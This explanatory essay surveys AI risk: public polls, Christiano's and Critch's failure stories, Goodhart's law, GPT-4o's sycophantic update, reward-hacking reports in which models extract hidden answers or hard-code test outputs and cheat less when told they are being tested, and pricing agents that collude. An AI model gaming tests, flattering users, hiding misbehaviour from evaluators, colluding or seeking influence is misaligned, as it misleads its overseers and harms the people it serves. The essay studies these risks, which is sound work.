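By September 2026, many Americans said they feared for humanity's survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten it. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News coverage such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combined these groups, but someone who sees a moderate risk may feel very differently from someone who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

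Fear of extinction from AI has risen since 2023 among American liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Old films are a poor explanation for this change, since both groups had decades to see *The Terminator*.

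It is less certain whether fear rose during autumn 2026. A rise is plausible because the Politico poll came just after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, and two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. But Politico's poll measured how large people thought the risk was, while Quinnipiac's measured concern, so the two results don't show a trend.

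In November, Gyges (2026) wrote in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that "everyone" seemed to have started worrying about the end of the world within the past week or two, as if they were living in a Terminator film. This is an anecdote, and the September polls show that the worry was already widespread two months earlier.

A poll about extinction also can't show how people think it would happen. Someone who told Quinnipiac they were concerned might have been imagining killer robots, an engineered disease or the abandoned farmland in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. The poll doesn't show whether extinction worries people more than losing a job does.

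Other results suggest that a threat from AI itself often isn't people's main worry. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

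A King's College London survey found similar worries in Britain, especially about entry-level jobs. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that one in five people thought AI would lead to civil unrest, a fear of violence by people rather than machines.

Loss of human connection appears less often in these polls, although alienation was one of the two biggest worries in the earlier British survey. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages are about jobs, unstable relationships or mental health. They also argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action, though people can fear extinction without joining a campaign about it.

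The claim that the public thinks mainly of killer robots is therefore half right at best. People readily think of robots when they hear "AI", and many now fear for human survival. But in surveys that list other fears, such as job losses or misuse, people are often at least as worried about those.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some people also worry that dramatic stories about the future draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Several experts interviewed for XR Stories also thought stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues.

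Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and 1,500 were in Britain. Participants read five short news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

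Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk also rated AI as more capable of causing these harms.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the existential stories lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. In that experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about as serious if they happened.

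*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the result but objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used to publicise it. The post argues that the phrase makes the finding more credible, because it shows that any bias Hoes had was against the side worried about existential risk.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people forget about present harms, but they are much weaker evidence about institutions. A legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect present harms even if every voter cared about both present and future ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms.

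*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Both links are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the concern about extinction. More money for AI doesn't have to mean less attention to its harms. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

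The experiments also compared existential risk as a whole with present harms, so they can't show whether stories about violent catastrophes make people less concerned about slow ones, such as gradual disempowerment. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception is that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI, and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

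### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

People who warn about AI often reject comparisons with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who imagine armed robots that hate humanity will find the subject ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger of advanced AI, complained in 2018 about journalists who put the Terminator on every article. *Apocalypse Delayed*, a chapter on *Terminator 2*, quotes the Caltech computer scientist Yisong Yue, who accepts that AI could do a lot of harm but says it won't resemble anything in these films.

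In *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, the forum writer skluug argues that denying the resemblance misleads people. The basic worry is that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, which is also the premise of the film.

The essay is right that Skynet doesn't hate anyone and attacks only to protect itself, which critics often miss. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and remove obstacles. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program compares humanity to a plague.

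skluug has two further objections to the denials. They are dishonest if advocates make them to avoid sounding silly and not because they are true. They are also short-sighted, because an audience that hears "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then a description of machines exterminating humanity will wonder what it has misunderstood. The essay grants that the film includes time travel and a fairly even fight, but argues that a superintelligent opponent would make the real danger worse than the film.

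Nobody in this dispute has tested which approach persuades people. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how two asteroid films in the 1990s coincided with political support for asteroid defence. But a comet had also just hit Jupiter, and Ord doubted that other risks could repeat this success. On Piper's side, 49% of respondents in the 2020 American survey called the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI unrealistic and 35% called it realistic, though respondents may have been thinking of the time travel rather than the AI.

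The comparison is fair for a takeover by force but much less fair for AI risk in general, as the essay's own example shows. In 2019 Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go badly, and the news site Vox presented both as unlike *The Terminator*. Christiano replied that Vox had misunderstood the second, in which AI systems seek influence that includes control of the military, and said that this one "really is more like Terminator". He thought Vox had described the first more accurately, the gradual decline that he called a whimper.

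## What happens when powerful systems pursue what can be measured?

Trial and error works only when somebody can score the results, and the gradual decline that Christiano called a whimper starts from this limit. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* illustrates it with a voter called Bob. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has to understand the question rather than rely on trial and error, because the result may take decades to appear and no count of votes would reveal it.

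Many goals have a measurable version that differs from the real aim. Police can lower the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and an investor can get richer on paper without gaining real control over resources. Institutions already drift toward the version they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to speed this up, since it can search through a huge number of strategies for improving anything that has a score. He expects human reasoning about the future to have less and less influence as a result.

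### Profits, complaints and good news

Christiano applies this to four institutions. Companies use profit as a proxy for the value they provide to customers, but eventually the most profitable strategies are manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies sometimes try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers just manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. A police force can reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer by hiding its failures and intimidating anyone who complains. If legislation only has to appear to solve problems, it does best when voters can't see the problems, so the systems behind it produce increasingly convincing stories about where the country is going.

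People would fix many of these problems at first. When a proxy went wrong, they would choose a better one and ban the worst abuses. If complaints to the police fell suspiciously, for example, a city could survey its residents instead. But as the systems get more complicated, people can no longer work out good repairs by reasoning, so they look for repairs by trial and error too. They then have to score the repairs, again by something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. Christiano expects millions of systems with simple goals to eventually work against any large attempt at reform.

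There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really get richer for a while. Many vaguely sense that something is wrong, but reformers don't know what to target, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. In the short term, the change looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

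The essay is a forecast, and Christiano offers no data for it. His cases also depend heavily on proxies eventually failing, so the argument needs a reason why a proxy that works well today would fail later.

### Why a good proxy goes bad

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, when British schools had to report how many pupils got at least a C in their exams at 16, they concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D. The target gave them little reason to help pupils who were certain to pass or certain to fail.

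Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb and doesn't predict how bad the result will be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to find out when an incomplete proxy does more harm than good. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The people give a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as high as it can.

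An invented care home is a simple example. It has 100 staff hours a day. Staff log the hours they spend on tasks such as washing and medication (a), but nobody logs the hours they spend talking with residents (b). The residents' welfare is

√a + √b, with a + b ≤ 100,

so each further hour of either kind helps a little less than the one before. The home starts with 30 hours of each and wastes the other 40. Then it buys scheduling software whose score is a alone.

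| Stage | Logged tasks, a (the score) | Conversation, b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| Idle hours go to logged tasks | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| Conversation shrinks | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| Conversation disappears | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

At first the software puts idle hours to use, and the residents benefit. Once no idle hours remain, it can raise its score only by taking time from conversation with the residents, which harms them. The score rises throughout, but by the end nobody talks to the residents, and they are worse off than when the home wasted 40 hours a day. Even a manager who could compare their welfare directly with its starting level would see no loss until conversation had fallen to about one hour a day. This helps explain how people could disagree about when things went wrong.

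Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the pattern is general. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem goes further and finds that welfare can fall below any level at all, under two conditions. One is that, for every level of welfare u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Here s is a state of the world, U(s) is its welfare, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that resources allow it. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

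The care home doesn't meet the condition about how far an omitted attribute can fall, because hours of conversation can't go below zero, so welfare never drops below 10. Something that can worsen indefinitely, such as a growing debt, could reduce welfare without limit. Even a limited loss could be serious if the proxy omits something like clean air. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that a powerful optimiser will strip away whatever its score omits, but the harm depends on what is omitted. The proof also assumes that nobody changes the proxy or switches the machine off.

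Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Total welfare depends on four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the health of the community. The system starts with varied content and a healthy community. When its software maximises only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, total welfare rises, levels off and then falls. Welfare also eventually falls if the software maximises any other two of the four attributes.

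A proxy can fail even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a score that is correct except for a small reward for reaching a useful stepping stone. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a far larger reward, but a long period with no reward follows each time. A system that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the stepping stone forever, like a charity that keeps raising money and never spends it.

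### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models partly by rating their responses and making highly rated ones more likely. For this update, it added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

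Before launch, the GPT-4o update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh their vague impression against good test results, and it decided to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

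This is a fairly clear case of a deployed system that did well on a proxy and badly on the goal behind it, although OpenAI made several changes at once and never isolated the effect of the clicks. People noticed the problem and fixed it within a week.

### Models that game their tests

Reward hacking means raising a score through a shortcut that bypasses the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate it had detected in any public model on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

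The cheating also made the measurement unreliable. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error. METR considered none of these figures robust.

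In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks and ran two sets of tests on the results. The agents could see the first set, which checked each feature separately. The second set was hidden and checked whether the features worked together, which the instructions also required. Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often much lower.

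The worst example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent first wrote a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was only a 2,900-line table of the expected answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts kept the table and dropped the real compiler because it used only the visible test scores to choose between them.

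Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked alone but not together. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the two scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since a program that fails the harder tests may be unfinished. It would make no difference to the care home's residents whether the software was cheating or hadn't learned about conversation, but it does matter for prevention, because a more capable agent might finish the program but might also find better exploits.

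Models seem to take shortcuts most often when problems are hard to solve honestly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put models in an environment that didn't contain the answers, and nearly all still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks models learn this habit from training environments where the answers do leak.

Rates of cheating vary a great deal between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Differences this large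 suggest that developers can reduce cheating.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% on *CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in ordinary assignments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal benchmark on which the model's rate was about 30%.

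peralice also added one line to a prompt, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, the cheating rate is itself a proxy that a model can satisfy without becoming more honest. METR had raised a similar concern in June, when it wrote that far fewer visible faults in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

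### Systems that seek influence

The second part of Christiano's essay deals with systems that only appear to cooperate. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence for its own ends would score well because good work is an effective way to gain responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They are more likely because many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence. But training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they become capable enough to fake them. Once influence-seeking systems exist, giving more power to systems that seem trustworthy mostly rewards the appearance of trustworthiness.

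At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and cause occasional trouble, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. The greater danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. A war or a cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave, which deepens the crisis and pushes other systems into conditions their training didn't cover. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling what is left than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects a lot of visible destruction in this scenario, so it isn't clearly a non-violent failure.

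He also describes a non-violent version. As armies and government offices automate, commanders rely on machinery with more and more parts. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The general may react strongly, but has to act through the same machinery. The minister's country has a similar problem, although its system has no aims of its own.

The 2026 findings are weak evidence for this part of the essay. A table of memorised answers is a shortcut to a score and doesn't indicate any wish for power. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse.

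### Can people keep fixing the proxy?

An obvious reply to Christiano is that people often revise their measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports this reply, and the care home shows how revision could work. If the manager forbids the software to change conversation hours, it stops at 70 hours of logged tasks and 30 of conversation, with welfare at 13.84. If the manager then scores the software on conversation instead, it moves hours back. Welfare peaks at 14.14 when each activity has 50 hours, so the manager has to stop the software there.

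Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly changing a machine's goal can guarantee improvement, but only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. Forbidding the machine to touch what its score leaves out is hard in practice, because there may be many such things and people may not know them all.

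OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is an example of revision. The company also promised to block future launches over concerns that it can't quantify, even when its metrics look good. But anyone who talks to the chatbot can easily spot flattery. Revision worked less reliably on the programming tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores on a database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

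Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a society that is very good at revising its measures. ("Outer" alignment concerns whether the goal people train a system on is the goal they really have.) Early on, a financial adviser program invests a client's money in a fraud, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People solve both problems by penalising systems whenever someone later discovers the deception. They audit the auditors and install cameras to monitor other cameras.

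But machines build more and more of this apparatus, until nobody understands it. Some AI auditors always report that everything is fine, while more sceptical ones always report a danger that they can't explain to people. People can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Eventually the machines seize the sensors, and every report after that is good. They also stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, so this story also ends in violence.

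Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. He deliberately made alignment somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected, and he thought it rather unlikely that the machines would all pursue a natural extension of their training goals. Still, the story shows a limit to the reply about revision, because people can correct a proxy only while they have some other way to see what it misses, as OpenAI's testers did when they talked to the chatbot.

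Capable AI might make some hard-to-measure goals easier to judge, for example by explaining a factory's accounts or finding the flaw in a proposed law. Christiano accepts that powerful AI assistants would do a great deal of alignment work in a world like the one he describes, but he left this work out of his story. Zhao and colleagues provide modest support. They found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had a gap.

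Developers also have to train the assistant on something they can measure. If they reward explanations that people find convincing, they may get an assistant that is good at persuading people. Christiano contrasts this with an assistant that helps people find out what is true. Developers can avoid this problem where they can check the answer later, as Zhao and colleagues did with their hidden tests. It is much harder to check advice on whether a new law will leave a country better off in thirty years, and an assistant that did well on checkable questions might not do as well on that one.

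In Christiano's story, the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. The pace would depend partly on regulation and partly on how hard countries such as the United States and China competed.

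## How can competition push people out of decisions?

A company whose software can agree a contract in a second has an advantage over one that waits for a manager to read it. Every company that gives up the wait puts pressure on the others to do the same, so people can lose their part in decisions even if nobody wants that to happen. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argued that this pressure could end in human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. ("Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors instead of one.)

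Critch's everyday example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who does what. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and the rest follow. Talking the whole group out of going can be easier than talking one person out of it.

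Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms do. A regulator who took this view would look at monopolies, unions and the regulator's own independence before any one company.

Critch thinks a feedback loop usually keeps such a process going. In a market, the loop is competition. Companies that rely on slow human decisions lose business to faster ones, no matter which company automates first.

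### The production web

Critch's main story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff and even settle quarrels, so they automate most of their own work. Companies that don't use the software fall behind.

The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Together they can eventually supply everything they need, because they include companies in materials, property, construction and power, as well as factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this group the production web. One company in it develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

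Goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies in the web switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors then can't trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Courts offer little help because under competition law they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices.

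By the time people agree that the companies' goals are a threat, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

Critch retells the story with the steps rearranged. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks also automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A fast version takes about two years. People lose control in every version, and Critch presents this as a sign that the order of events matters less than the competition driving them.

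The variations illustrate the claim but don't test it, because an author decides how his own stories end. They also depend on the assumption that companies nearly always adopt the most efficient method, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may refuse to deal with a machine.

### Who is accountable?

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) places the production web in a taxonomy of harms that AI could do to whole societies. The taxonomy sorts these harms by who is accountable and what those people expected or intended.

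| Type | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group | The production web |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Creators who expected no major effect on society | A surprisingly addictive free program |
| 3. Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large effect but no serious risk | A popular product that solves the problems it creates only for its own users |
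| 4. Willful indifference | Creators who foresaw harm and accepted it | Pollution as a side effect of profit |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Non-state creators who intended harm | Terrorism |
| 6. State weaponization | States that intended harm | War |

Critch and Russell also illustrate the first type with a smaller story. Employers use a free algorithm to predict which applicants will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look right. No single employer or police officer created the cycle or could end it alone.

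The first and fourth types are less distinct than they appear in the table. A board shows a little willful indifference when it hears a warning about its software but keeps using the software to stay competitive. The production web could consist of thousands of such decisions, each too small to cause the disaster on its own.

Their version of the story also ends less peacefully. At best, people organise a shutdown and then endure decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the automated companies or die before they can defend themselves.

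### Two firms and a choice about oversight

In this invented example, two firms compete. Each can keep human oversight of its software, or drop it and move faster. The numbers are yearly profits in millions.

| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A drops oversight** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

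If Firm B keeps oversight, Firm A earns 10 by keeping it too and 14 by dropping it. If Firm B drops oversight, Firm A earns 4 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. Firm A earns 4 more by dropping oversight in both cases, which makes dropping it a dominant strategy. Firm B faces the same choice, so both firms drop oversight and earn 8, although both would have earned 10 if they had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more careful reasoning by better managers would not change the outcome.

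A binding rule can change the outcome. Suppose a regulator fines any firm that drops oversight 5 million. If the other firm keeps oversight, a firm now earns 9 million by dropping it and 10 million by keeping it. If the other firm drops it, those figures are 3 million and 4 million. Any fine above 4 million would work, and the rule would leave both firms better off. But a regulator who catches only one violation in four needs a fine above 16 million. The rule also has to cover both firms. If Firm B is in a country without the rule, Firm A obeys and earns 4 million while Firm B earns 14 million, which is why the stricter countries in Critch's story relax their rules.

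Repetition can help even without a regulator. Suppose the firms play every year, and each keeps oversight until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 4 once and loses 2 in every later year. If d is the value the firm puts on a million next year, as a fraction of a million now, the arrangement holds when

4 ≤ 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least 2/3. Many firms are that patient. But if a firm can hide the change for a second year, it gains 4 twice, and d has to be at least 0.82. A firm that hopes to win the whole market next year may not care about later years at all. The arrangement also has an unpleasant feature, which is that the punishment for dropping oversight is for the other firm to drop it too.

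### Programs that keep prices high

Repeated play can hold software to an unspoken arrangement, but in the best-known experiments the arrangement hurts the public. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market, usually two at a time. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each one keeps a table with a score, Q, for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the set of prices in recent rounds. After each round it updates one score:

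new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest score and occasionally tries a random one.

In each experiment's 1,000 sessions, the programs typically set prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but was still substantial with three or four.

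The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, programs without memory, which couldn't punish anyone, held back output even more than programs with memory. They may have just learned badly, and a firm would probably replace them. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs came close to the best strategy available to them, so a firm would have reason to keep them. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and these programs made none.

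The experiment's main weakness was that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided this by using GPT-4, which needed no training for the job. Two copies of the model set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of who was setting the rival's prices.

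Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that profit was important, and the other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. In their market, a product that costs 1 to make has a competitive price of about 1.47, which is what it would sell for if each firm chose its best price for a single round. The monopoly price is about 1.92. Prices averaged 1.69 with the prompt about undercutting. They were higher with the prompt about profit, and total profits came close to a monopoly's. In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

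The models' notes suggested that they kept prices high to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to early rounds and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its prices rose substantially. This is good evidence that such notes affect prices, but avoiding price wars is probably not the whole explanation, since only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned them. The effects of small changes in wording were also hard to predict. Telling the models to prefer earlier profit to later profit should have weakened collusion, but the average price barely changed.

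These models have the same incentive as the two firms with a choice about oversight. When Fish and colleagues gave each firm a different prompt, both still charged high prices, but the firm whose prompt mentioned selling more charged less and earned more. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models choosing how much of several products to make divided the market between them.

All of these markets were simulations with few sellers, and there is less evidence from real firms. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though these firms may differ from others in many other ways. They also report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

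In the flash crash of May 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted badly and very quickly caused a fall in stock prices that no company had planned. Critch and Russell treat the crash as an example of diffused responsibility. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards, partly because an exchange can stop trading for an hour. This would be harder in most of the economy, since people still need services such as food deliveries while engineers look for a fault.

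The crash and the experiments make one part of Critch's argument credible, that programs can jointly produce an outcome nobody asked for. They provide much less support for the rest, because the firms in the pricing experiments did very well while customers paid more, whereas in the production web the owners die too.

### Why would the owners let this happen?

Paul Christiano raised this objection with Critch in the comments on the 2021 essay. He argued that if each company's AI serves its shareholders, competition explains why the company produces and invests so much, but not why the shareholders never receive the proceeds. An AI chief executive serving them would tell the board what it expected to happen. If food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food as it had to build factories.

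Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the AI meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. Then the board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals and tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can arrange it, partly because of competition law. Critch also warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, since multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero.

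Christiano meant this as a description of misaligned AI. A system that satisfies its owners with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a central example of the problem alignment research tries to solve.

In the game with two firms, each earns 8 instead of 10 when both drop oversight, so the software must serve its owners less well without supervision. If it served them just as well, both firms could drop oversight and still earn at least 10, and the owners would have no dilemma. So Christiano is right that the story needs imperfectly aligned software. Critch replies that competition could lead people to knowingly accept such software.

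They also disagreed about how expensive it is to look after people. Critch feared that companies or cultures that aim only to grow would outcompete those with human aims. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human purposes. He estimated that the owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, it falls by only about a third. Either way, the owner would still be thousands of times richer than at the start.

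Critch answered that growth-seeking groups could gain an advantage in steps too small to alarm any government, and that rivals would then copy them to keep up. Christiano asked why these groups would be better at gaining influence, since people with human aims can invest too, and he never got an example that satisfied him. This is probably the weakest part of Critch's case.

Another participant, the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that a few governments could stop the process. He said that the United States and China already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders in time. Critch was less confident. His personal estimates in 2021 were at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover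 by a single power.

The practical dispute was about what new researchers should work on. Christiano favoured work on making each AI serve its owner, and Critch favoured work on helping companies and countries bargain with each other. Rohin Shah thought that solving either problem would make the production web much less plausible, and Critch agreed.

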